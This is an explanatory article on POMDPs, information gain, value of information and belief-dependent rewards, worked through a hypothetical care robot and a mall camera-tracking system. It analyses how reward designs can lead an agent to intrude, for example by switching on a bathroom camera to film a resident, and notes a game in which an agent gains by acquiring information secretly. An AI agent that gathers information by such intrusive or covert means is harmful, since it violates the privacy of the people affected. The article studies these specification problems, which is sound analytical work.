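# When rewarding AI agents for gathering information leads to unwanted behavior

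## How an agent acts on incomplete information

People, robots and computer programs often have to act before they know everything relevant to the choice. A doctor cannot see inside the patient, and a delivery robot may not be sure which corridor it is in. Such an agent can act on its best guess, or it can gather information first by ordering a test, reading a sign or asking somebody. Designers usually want artificial agents to gather information when it matters, so they either reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty or give it a task that it does badly while uncertain. Both methods work, but they can also lead to unwanted behavior, because the surest way to learn something may be to read a private file or watch a person who has not agreed to it.

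### States, actions and observations

The usual model of an agent acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It extends the simpler Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state of the world and is uncertain only about the results of its actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the POMDP from operations research into AI planning. The paper begins with a robot finding its way around an office building. Sometimes the robot turns too far, and sometimes a corridor looks like a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but not know whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh.

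A POMDP has six parts:

- a set of states, the ways the world could be, which the agent never sees directly;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the payoff for taking action a in state s;
- a set of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

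The agent's goal is to maximize the total reward it expects over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

Nothing in the list separates actions that gather information from actions that change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues stress this because, in general, every action has both effects. Stopping to ask for directions also delays the robot, and a robot that crashes at the end of a corridor learns that the corridor is a dead end. So an agent that solves a POMDP well has no separate curiosity module that a designer could inspect or turn down. It takes whichever action scores best overall, and sometimes that action is useful only for the information it provides.

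A care robot has to bring medicine to a resident, who is in the bedroom with probability 0.8 and in the bathroom with probability 0.2. The robot doesn't know which room the resident is in. It gets a reward of 10 for bringing the medicine to the right door and 0 for the wrong one. Before choosing, it can listen once from the hallway, which carries no penalty and points to the right room 90% of the time. It can also switch on a camera in the bathroom, with a penalty of 0.5. The camera always reveals where the resident is, because an empty bathroom means the resident is in the bedroom. The problem has two states, four actions and a handful of observations. The penalty is only for running the camera, and the reward function doesn't account for how the resident feels about a camera in the bathroom.

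The numbers are invented, but robots of roughly this kind exist. *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) describes tests of a robot called Pearl in a retirement community near Pittsburgh, where it reminded elderly residents of appointments and walked them there. Pearl used a POMDP with 516 states to choose its highest-level actions, and the variables it had to estimate included the person's location. It found people by comparing its sensor readings with a stored map of the building and treating large differences as people.

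### What the agent believes

An agent that cannot see the state needs to base its actions on more than its latest observation or the most probable state. If the office robot used only its latest observation, it would behave identically in every corridor that looked the same. It should also behave differently when it is 51% sure of its position than when it is 99% sure, even though the most probable state may be the same in both cases.

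The standard answer is a belief, a probability distribution over all the states given everything the agent has done and seen. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief makes the rest of the history redundant, because no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the agent's estimate of the present state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

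b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that would have made the observation likely. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to one.

For the care robot the sum is trivial, because listening does not move the resident. The probability that the resident is in the bedroom and the robot hears a bedroom sound is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The probability that the resident is in the bathroom and the robot mishears a bedroom sound is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A bedroom sound therefore has a total probability of 0.74, and after hearing one, the robot's belief that the resident is in the bedroom is 0.72 ÷ 0.74 = 0.973. For a bathroom sound, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the bathroom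 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the bedroom, so the belief that the resident is in the bathroom is 0.18 ÷ 0.26 = 0.692.

The robot hears equally well in both cases. The results differ because its starting belief favored the bedroom, so a bedroom sound confirms that belief, while a bathroom sound has to outweigh it.

An agent can also learn from not seeing what it is looking for. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is somewhere in a row of four cells. The third cell from the west is the goal, which the robot would recognize if it were there. At first, it is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. The probability that it is in the westernmost cell drops from 33% to 10%. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, it can be 74% sure that it is at the eastern end.

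### Measuring uncertainty

To pay an agent for becoming less uncertain, a designer needs a number for uncertainty. The most common choice is Shannon entropy, which for a belief b is

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

and comes out in bits. It is zero when the agent is certain. With two states it reaches its maximum of one bit when both are equally likely. The care robot starts with 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

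| | Probability of this sound | Belief in bedroom | Belief in bathroom | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before listening | – | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.72 |
| After a bedroom sound | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.18 |
| After a bathroom sound | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.89 |

The expected entropy after listening is the average of the entropies for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89 = 0.36 bits. The information gain of listening is the expected drop in entropy, 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits. The camera removes all uncertainty, so its information gain is the full 0.72 bits.

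In the last row of the table, a bathroom sound leaves the robot *more* uncertain than it was before it listened, because the evidence conflicts with its starting belief. Information gain is an average over the possible observations, which the agent can calculate in advance, so a single observation can still make the agent less certain.

Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, define information gain more generally, as the expected reduction in any suitable measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. They measure the reduction from the belief after the action has affected the world but before the observation arrives. For a resident who stays put, this is the same as the starting belief. Under any of these measures, the gain depends only on probabilities. It differs from the value of information, which is how much an observation raises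 the expected payoff of a decision.

### Two ways to pay for information

An agent will often gather information even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a toy problem that has become a standard test. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door incurs a penalty of 100. Listening incurs a penalty of 1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. If both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger, opening one yields −45 on average, so the agent does better to listen. When the game goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, which makes it about 97% sure. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rises from two to five.

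In that problem, the reward function penalizes listening and never rewards it directly. The agent still listens, and listens more when its hearing is less accurate, because listening helps it get the prize and avoid the tiger. Listening here is *instrumental* behavior, which an agent adopts because it helps to reach something else that is rewarded. An *implicit information reward* is a reward for finishing a task when finding missing information helps the agent finish it.

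In a sample dialogue from Pineau and colleagues, the robot Pearl earned 100 for doing what the person wanted, such as reading out the listings for the right television channel, and lost 1 for asking which channel the person meant. When the speech recognizer returned something garbled, Pearl asked. Pineau and colleagues compared Pearl with a controller that ignored the uncertainty in the speech signal. With people whose speech was hard to recognize, that controller finished sooner because it never stopped to ask, but it made many more errors. Pearl also made more errors when every action carried the same penalty than when asking a question was penalized less than going to the wrong place. The designers therefore influenced how the robot used questions by setting rewards and penalties for its actions, without rewarding it for gaining knowledge.

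An *explicit information reward*, by contrast, is a reward for reducing uncertainty itself. The familiar case is surveillance. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a camera system that tracks people in a shopping mall. Such a system can use only some of its cameras at any moment, so it must choose the ones that keep its uncertainty about where people are as low as possible. It does nothing else with the information. If it detects something suspicious, a human operator, who is not part of the model, decides how to react.

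*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) considers the objection that information is always a means to an end, so a properly stated problem would reward only the end. It gives the practical reply that designers often separate gathering information from using it. For example, they may send a robot to explore an area without knowing what it will find, and so without knowing what anyone should do about it. This seems to describe accurately how people build such systems. But the model then leaves out what the information is for, so a reward computed from the agent's belief alone is the same for a bit of information the operator badly needs as for one nobody will ever use.

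The difference between implicit and explicit information rewards is smaller than their names suggest. Araya-López and colleagues also discuss medical diagnosis, where a designer can reward the agent for a correct final diagnosis. This reward is implicit because it is given for a task, even though the task is only to identify the illness. Formally, an implicit information reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken, as in any ordinary POMDP, while an explicit one depends on the agent's belief.

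Both kinds of reward now appear in the training of language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task over several turns of searching and reading. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one reward for the final answer and another for how much of the correct answer appears in the search results. *CIGPO* (2026) rewards each turn in which the agent reads evidence by the resulting rise in the log-probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer. *InfoPO* (2026) doesn't need the correct answer for its information reward. It compares how probable the agent's next action is with the latest feedback visible and with that feedback masked, and rewards the difference. *ECHO* (2026) is closest to the POMDP tradition. It argues that an agent should get credit for evidence according to how useful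 it was given the agent's belief at the time, not merely because the agent found it on the way to a success.

Several of these papers use the phrase "information gain" for something other than an expected fall in entropy. The *CIGPO* measure, for instance, rewards movement toward the truth and can be negative. If the care robot's resident is in the bedroom, a bedroom sound would earn the robot 0.28 bits and a misleading bathroom sound would earn it −1.38 bits. Averaged over every combination of room and sound, the measure equals the expected fall in entropy, 0.36 bits. This match depends on the robot's probabilities being accurate, and only a trainer who already knows the answer can calculate the measure.

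If the care robot is rewarded directly for each bit of information it gains, using the bathroom camera earns it twice as much as listening, even when there is no medicine to deliver. If it is rewarded only for deliveries, using the camera may still be worth the penalty for running it, because a trip to the wrong door loses the robot 10 units of reward. Nobody intended either design to film a person in the bathroom. When does rewarding information, either directly or through the task, lead to unwanted behavior?

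## What a piece of information is worth to a decision

The bathroom camera gives the care robot twice as many bits as listening from the hallway, but the number of bits doesn't show how much better the robot will do its job. The value of information measures that improvement, so a designer can use it to tell whether an inquiry serves the task.

### Deciding with and without the observation

The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after observing, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. If U(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, the value of an observation with possible results o is

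VOI = Σₒ Pr(o) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | o) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

In the term before the minus sign, the agent picks the best action for each result it might see, while in the term after it, the agent has to pick one action for all of them.

Without any information, the care robot should take the medicine to the bedroom, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it listens first, it should go wherever the sound comes from. The sound comes from the bedroom with probability 0.74, and going there then has an expected payoff of 9.73. It comes from the bathroom with probability 0.26, and going there then has an expected payoff of 6.92. Averaged over both cases, listening first has an expected payoff of 9. The camera always reveals the right door, so using it raises the payoff to 10.

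| | Information gain (bits) | Expected payoff | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | – | 8 | – |
| Listen first | 0.36 | 9 | 1 |
| Use the camera first | 0.72 | 10 | 2 (1.5 after the penalty for running it) |

Now suppose a nurse has already delivered the medicine. The robot is as uncertain as before about where the resident is, and the camera would still remove all 0.72 bits of that uncertainty. But each action now earns the same reward in both states, so the two parts of the formula are equal and both observations are worth zero. A robot rewarded only for deliveries would leave the camera off to save the 0.5.

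In the 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, works through a company's bid for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. The company's best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Finding out the rival bid would double that profit, adding another 27/96. Finding out its own cost exactly would add only 1/96, because the decision hardly depends on it, so the company could spend months studying its costs and gain almost nothing.

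Finding out both numbers would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that can bid just below its rival also needs to know whether the contract is worth winning. In the robot's case, the combined value of the observations is less than their sum. The camera is worth 2 on its own, but only 1 on average to a robot that has already listened. A designer therefore can't assign each observation a fixed value and add up the values.

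A POMDP involves many decisions in a row, so the comparison has to cover whole policies. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) adapts Howard's idea by comparing the best policy with a naive one that plans as if future observations would never change its beliefs. The difference in expected reward is the value of information. A naive care robot would go straight to the bedroom, because it would expect using the camera only to lose it 0.5 in reward.

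Nobody can list in advance all the decisions that a fact could affect. A person who pokes at an odd patch of soil out of curiosity sometimes finds something valuable, where an agent that calculates the value of each inquiry might walk past. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, replies that an agent can learn from experience which kinds of investigation tend to be useful, and set aside time for them without valuing knowledge for its own sake. That seems right in principle, but it makes the value of information harder for a designer to check, since an agent can justify almost any inquiry by pointing to a decision that might come up later.

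### Why free information shouldn't hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given many further facts. Under the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, but anyone placing a bet would rather use the one based on more facts.

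The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. Good proved that an agent who maximizes expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are, never expects to do worse by making a free observation before deciding. Let a* be the action that looks best now. After any observation o, the agent can still take a*, so

maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ≥ E[U(a*) | o]

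We average both sides over the possible observations, weighting each by its probability. The left side becomes the expected payoff of deciding after the observation. The right side becomes E[U(a*)], the expected payoff of deciding now, because the agent's forecasts of a*'s payoff after each possible observation average to its present forecast. The value of information is the left side minus the right, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if a* remains a best action after every possible observation.

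Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, summarize the proof by saying that an average of maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average. Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used, had explained in 1954 that "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related result in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

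The theorem is about averages, so a free observation can still lower the reward an agent expects. When a care robot hears a sound from the bathroom, the expected reward of its best action drops from 8 to 6.92. Listening still helped the robot choose better. The 8 was for going to the bedroom, and after the sound, the expected reward for going there is only 3.08.

### More bits, less value

An observation can't be worth more than *perfect information*, which reveals the true state before the agent acts. For the care robot, perfect information is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and the camera already provides it. A sharper camera, or a second one in the bedroom, would add no value. Designers can often calculate this limit before they know what sensors are available, so they know when to stop looking for better ones.

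An observation that changes no decision is worth nothing, even if it is informative. Suppose the resident is in the bedroom with probability 0.95. Listening still has an information gain of 0.12 bits. But even after a bathroom sound, the bedroom is 68% likely, so the robot goes there whatever it hears. Perfect information would be worth only 0.5 here, the same as the penalty for running the camera.

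Ranking two observations by bits can even give the opposite order from ranking them by value. Suppose the original robot, with the resident in the bedroom 80% of the time, can choose between two sensors. A poor microphone identifies the right room 85% of the time. A pressure mat in the bed detects the resident 70% of the time when they are in the bedroom, and never gives a false alarm. The mat has the larger information gain, 0.28 bits against 0.26. But if the mat registers nothing, the bedroom is still the better guess, at 55%, so the mat never changes where the robot goes and is worth nothing. The microphone raises the expected payoff from 8 to 8.5, but a robot rewarded in bits would choose the mat.

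A designer can be sure that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible utility function if and only if the second source is a garbled version of the first. A source is a garbled version of another if somebody could produce its signals by adding random noise to the other's. The statistician David Blackwell showed this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and extended it to experiments with infinitely many possible outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). The version given here follows Green and Stokey, who state it for finite sets of observations.

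The camera passes this test against the hallway microphone, because anyone who knows from the camera where the resident is could imitate the microphone by naming the wrong room one time in ten. Neither the mat nor the poor microphone passes against the other. The mat sometimes makes the robot certain that the resident is in the bedroom, and adding noise to the microphone's signal could never do that. The microphone is better for this delivery, and adding noise to the mat's signal could not make up the difference. For a robot that should enter the bedroom only when it is certain that the resident is there, the mat would be the better sensor.

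QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent test, due to the statistician Morris DeGroot. The stronger source must lower expected uncertainty at least as much as the weaker one under every concave measure of uncertainty. A designer who rewards falling entropy is using only one such measure, which can't establish that a sensor is better for every decision, or for the decision at hand.

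Blackwell's result also covers deliberately degraded sensors. A blurred picture is a garbled version of a sharp one, so blurring can never make a camera more valuable to the robot, though it may leave its value unchanged. A device that reports only whether the bathroom is occupied discards nearly everything in the picture, but it is still worth the full 2 to a robot that just needs to choose a door.

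### When free information does harm

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false." The algebra is sound, so at least one premise must fail. Savage's remark helps find where, because in the counterexamples the agent, or somebody else, can't simply ignore the observation.

Observing something can change it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, uses an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to make sure it works and so uses it up. Learning can also spoil the outcome directly. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to reveal the end of a novel or the details of a surprise party. They don't count such offers as free information, because the knowledge changes how much the outcome is worth.

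Good also assumes that the agent will handle the evidence correctly and knows that it will. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into the prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should refuse to look at the result. A more ordinary fault can also make information harmful. If the care robot's microphone is right only 60% of the time but the robot still assumes 90%, it will calculate that listening is worth 1. It will then follow the sound and earn 6 on average, when it could have earned 8 by not listening. The theorem guarantees only that an agent *expects* to gain, according to probabilities that may be wrong.

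Information can leave an agent worse off if other people react to what the agent knows. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which two players are unsure which of two equally likely states they are in. While both are ignorant, player 2 chooses a safe move, player 1 cooperates, and each gets 2. If player 2 learns the state, the safe move is no longer best, because each state has a riskier move that would give player 2 more. Player 1 knows this and switches to a defensive move, which leaves player 2 with at most 1.5. Player 2 would therefore turn down the information even if it were free.

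The loss depends on player 1 knowing that player 2 has looked. If player 2 could learn the state in secret, player 1 would keep cooperating and player 2 would get 3. So the game gives player 2 a reason to avoid acquiring information openly and to seek the same information secretly.

Economists have found something similar in markets. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), Hirshleifer describes a community in which everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 units next year in state *a*, which has probability 0.6, or 80 units in state *b*. People can trade claims to next year's corn, but nobody can grow more. Someone who secretly learns that state *a* is coming can sell claims on state *b*, which nobody else knows are worthless, and buy claims on state *a*. Hirshleifer calculates that advance knowledge of the state raises this person's expected utility from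 9.54 to 10.21. If everybody learns the state at once, prices adjust, people keep the corn they started with, and expected utility stays at 9.54.

So the informed person's gain is other people's loss, and the information is worthless to the community as a whole. If people start with different amounts of corn, announcing the state before trading begins can even do harm, because they can no longer trade claims to protect themselves against the state that is bad for them. Hirshleifer concludes that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider *not* to reveal the state. Public information does help once people can also change what they produce, since they can then invest in the right crop. Good's theorem still holds for a single trader acting privately in such a market, but it doesn't imply that a group will be better off when its members know more.

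The remaining exceptions involve a lone agent and depend on how it represents uncertainty or risk. Good's agent assigns one exact probability to every event. Some philosophers and statisticians think that an agent with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such an agent may pay to avoid free information. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that agents of this kind are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the prediction they must make.

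Bradley and Steele illustrate the problem with two urns. Each holds ten marbles, and together they contain ten black and ten white, but nobody knows how the colors are split between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Now suppose the agent learns which urn the coin selected. That urn could contain any number of black marbles from none to ten, so the agent's probability of black widens from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1, which is called *dilation*. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected payoff will now refuse the bet, because the worst case is a loss of 1. Refusing leaves it with nothing, while the bet was worth 1 before it learned the urn, so it would have paid any amount less than 1 to avoid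 learning it.

Wheeler takes dilation as a reason to qualify Good's principle and to accept that ignorance is sometimes an advantage. Bradley and Steele reply that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it, and they look for a better decision rule. The one they favor excludes only clearly inferior options, so it permits the agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. This is a fairly modest improvement, though Bradley and Steele note that no rule for imprecise probabilities does better in this respect. The harm also seems to come from a rule that makes the agent update on the urn's name and then act on the worst case, rather than from knowing the name itself.

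Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which a cautious agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The agent values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose the function is the square of the probability, and the care robot can also leave the medicine with a nurse for a guaranteed payoff of 9.4. After a bedroom sound, the robot values a trip to the bedroom at 0.973² × 10 = 9.47, so it would go. After a bathroom sound, it would leave the medicine with the nurse.

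Before listening, however, the robot has to evaluate that whole plan. The plan yields 0 with probability 0.02, 9.4 with probability 0.26 and 10 with probability 0.72. The robot values this at 0.98² × 9.4 + 0.72² × 0.6 = 9.34, which is less than the 9.4 it gets by going to the nurse without listening. For an ordinary maximizer, the same plan is worth 9.64, so free listening is a clear gain. The cautious robot would be willing to listen if it could commit to going to the nurse whatever it hears, but it knows that after a bedroom sound it will prefer the trip.

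Skyrms finds a comparable failure in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what the act would be evidence of. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. An evidential player takes just the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. The player would refuse a free look inside the box before choosing. After looking, the player would have no reason to leave the thousand, so the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

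These exceptions matter less for the standard POMDP agent than their number suggests. This agent has one exact belief, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximizes ordinary expected reward. If its model is accurate and nobody reacts to what it knows, it never expects to do worse by having more information. It can prefer not to observe only if its reward function penalizes observing or the act of observing affects the task.

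### Costs that the calculation leaves out

Good counts evidence as free when collecting and using it costs the decision maker almost nothing. Costs to anyone else enter the formula only if the agent's own utility includes them. Howard's company would gain 27/96 from knowing the rival bid, whether it works the bid out from public records or bribes a clerk to open the envelope. That is also the most the company should pay to learn the bid, so the formula sets the same limit on a research budget as on a bribe.

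The care robot shows that this calculation can do little for someone whose interests it omits. The robot's best policy is to listen first and then decide whether to use the camera. It leaves the camera off after a bedroom sound, when using it would be worth 0.27, less than the penalty of 0.5. It switches the camera on after a bathroom sound, when using it is worth 3.08. This policy earns 9.67 on average, compared with 9.5 for using the camera every time.

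It also reduces camera use from every delivery to 26% of them, but the robot now uses the camera exactly when it has heard somebody in the bathroom. It still films the resident there on 18% of deliveries, compared with 20% if it always used the camera, so the intrusion on the resident falls by only a tenth.

A designer could account for the resident's objection by raising the penalty for using the camera. The penalty would have to be above 3.08 to keep the robot from ever using it. That threshold depends on the reward for a delivery. If someone later doubles the reward to 20 because the medicine is urgent, the robot will switch the camera on again unless the penalty is above 6.15.

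## Rewarding an agent directly for being certain

The care robot has deliveries to make, so its designer can weigh the penalty for the bathroom camera against the reward for a delivery. The shopping-mall camera system has no such task, because its human operators make the decisions. If designers can't list those decisions, they can't calculate how valuable information is for making them, so they usually reward the system for being certain instead.

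An ordinary reward function R(s, a) has trouble expressing a reward for certainty. Araya-López and colleagues give the example of a search for a hidden object. A robot that has looked everywhere except one place knows where the object is without having seen it. But a reward that depends only on the state and the action is the same for this robot as for one that stands in the same spot and does the same thing without knowing where the object is. The designer could include the whole history of the search in the state, but the number of states would then grow very rapidly.

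### Two ways to write the reward

Araya-López and colleagues instead compute the reward from the agent's belief, and call the resulting model a ρPOMDP, after the Greek letter rho that stands for the reward. The most common choice is negative entropy, shifted so that it is never below zero:

ρ(b) = log₂|S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Here |S| is the number of states. With two rooms, the care robot would earn 0 when both are equally likely, 1 when it is certain, and 0.28 at its starting belief. The designer can use other measures, or add ordinary rewards and penalties, as long as ρ is *convex*, meaning its graph curves upward, with high values at confident beliefs and low ones in between. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function is then convex too. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each belief if it acts as well as possible.

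Most POMDP solvers need the value function to be *piecewise linear* (made of straight pieces) as well as convex. They store it as a finite list of vectors, each giving the payoff of one plan in every state. A plan's expected payoff is the average of those numbers weighted by the belief, so with two states it plots as a straight line. The agent picks the plan whose line is highest at its current belief, so the value function is the upper edge of all the lines, which is convex and piecewise linear. Negative entropy is a smooth curve, so no finite list of vectors can reproduce it exactly.

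The solution is to approximate the curve with tangents. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the highest of several tangents gives a good approximation from below. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the designer adds tangents at more closely spaced beliefs. They had to work around the failure of the standard proof, which doesn't apply because the slope of the entropy curve becomes infinite as the agent approaches certainty. In practice, a few tangents may be enough. In a simulated tracking task, Satsangi and colleagues found that three per state worked as well as four.

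Matthijs Spaan and colleagues proposed a different model in 2015, the POMDP with information rewards, or POMDP-IR. At each step, the agent takes a normal action, such as switching on a camera, and also predicts the state. The prediction doesn't affect the world, but in the simplest version the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent's best strategy is to predict the state it thinks most likely, so its expected reward for the prediction is the probability it assigns to that state. An ordinary reward function can therefore reward knowledge if the agent has to predict the state.

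Satsangi and colleagues proved that ρPOMDPs and POMDP-IRs are equivalent when the belief reward is piecewise linear. To turn a ρPOMDP into a POMDP-IR, they create one prediction for each vector in the belief reward. The reward for making that prediction in a given state is the vector's entry for that state. To turn a POMDP-IR into a ρPOMDP, they use each prediction's rewards as a vector. Matching policies then have the same value at every belief, so a result proved for one model also holds for the other.

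In their example with two states, the designer draws tangents to negative entropy at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent gets −0.35 for a correct prediction and −1.21 for a wrong one. These are approximately the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. The agent is in effect forecasting a 70% chance of one state, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. If it could announce any forecast, its best choice would be its actual belief, and its expected reward would be exactly the negative entropy of that belief. So a reward for low entropy is also a prediction reward, but for an agent that has to state probabilities instead of naming one state.

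Rewarding an agent for naming the correct state is a much coarser test. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) calculated how far a reward of 1 for a correct answer can be from negative entropy. After shifting one of them by a constant, the gap is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1, where n is the number of states. With two states, the gap is at most 0.31 and entropy is at most 0.69. With 2,500 states, those limits are 6.82 and 7.82, and the gap reaches its limit when the agent is certain. They recommend narrowing the gap by offering more kinds of prediction, including the option to abstain.

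### Tracking people in a shopping mall

Satsangi and colleagues tested their method on four hours of recordings from 13 security cameras in a shopping mall. Software had turned the recordings into 9,915 tracks, each showing one person's position over time. They divided the mall into 20 cells, added a state for people who had left, and used the tracks to estimate how people moved from cell to cell. Nobody had recorded the shoppers' true positions, so the researchers matched tracks of the same person by hand where the cameras' views overlapped, and treated a weighted average of the matched tracks as the person's true position.

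The system received a reward of 1 for correctly predicting which cell a person was in. The researchers compared it with a "coverage" policy, which was rewarded for having the person in view. The system rewarded for predictions did substantially better with various numbers of cameras. A camera that covers a large area can have someone in view without showing which cell they are in, and the coverage policy's reward did not depend on identifying the cell.

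In simulations, the coverage policy kept looking at the cell where it estimated the person to be. Once the other policy had a good estimate, it checked the neighboring cells, where the person might go next, so it found them sooner after they moved. Its advantage grew when it had to track two or three people at once.

With more cameras, the system has many more combinations to compare. The researchers' planner avoids comparing them all by adding one camera at a time, always the one that helps most. When choosing 3 cameras out of 11, it ran about nine times as fast as the standard method and earned nearly as much reward.

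In most of these simulations, the system could not leave every camera off. When the researchers allowed it only 15 camera uses in 50 steps, a planner that looked several steps ahead saved them for moments of high uncertainty, while one that looked a single step ahead used them up as fast as it could. The limit made the system selective, since its reward contained no penalty for looking. The model assumes that choosing a camera doesn't change what people do, which seems reasonable for fixed cameras in a mall but less so for a robot that follows somebody around.

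An agent can earn this kind of reward without calculating a belief. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues used the same mall recordings to train two neural networks, one to choose among ten cameras and one to predict the person's position on a 50-by-50 grid. The first network earned a reward whenever the second predicted correctly. On 500 test tracks, the pair did better than both random choices and a coverage policy. A more traditional method, which represented the belief with 1,500 sample positions, earned less than half as much as the pair.

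### Why the agent never declines a free look

Before an observation, the agent's belief is the average of the beliefs it might have afterwards, weighted by their probabilities. For the care robot, 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8. Jensen's inequality says that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. If bₒ is the belief after observation o, then

Σₒ Pr(o) ρ(bₒ) ≥ ρ(Σₒ Pr(o) bₒ) = ρ(b)

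The left side is the reward the agent expects if it looks, and the right side is the reward it expects if it doesn't. Looking can therefore never lower the expected reward, provided it carries no penalty and doesn't change the world. The value function is also convex, so the same holds for the total future reward.

Good's theorem applies the same inequality to the expected payoff of the best action, which is also a convex function of the belief. So neither an agent rewarded for certainty nor one rewarded for deliveries has a reason to refuse free information. The entropy curve has no straight stretches, so an agent rewarded for certainty expects to gain from any observation that might change its belief, whatever the observation is about. By contrast, the expected reward for naming the right state is made of straight lines that meet at a kink, where the most likely state changes. A single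 observation raises that expected reward only if it might move the belief past the kink.

For example, a care robot that is already 95% sure of the bedroom earns no extra prediction reward by listening once, because it would give the same answer whichever sound it heard. Listening once can still be useful if the robot then listens again. If the errors are independent and both sounds come from the bathroom, the probability of the bedroom falls to 19% and the robot changes its answer. Listening twice raises its chance of being right from 95% to 98.1%.

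Adding possible answers also adds kinks. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a right answer, loses 9 for a wrong one, and can decline to answer. When it is 95% sure, answering at once earns 0.5 on average. If it listens to one sound first and declines after a bathroom sound, it earns 0.81 on average, so even a single sound is now worth hearing.

A prediction reward that pays the care robot 10 for naming the right room is much like its original task, where it earns 10 for taking the medicine to the right door. But the similarity helps only if somebody needs to know the room. If the robot earns 10 for naming the resident's room even when no medicine is due, the camera is still worth 2 to it.

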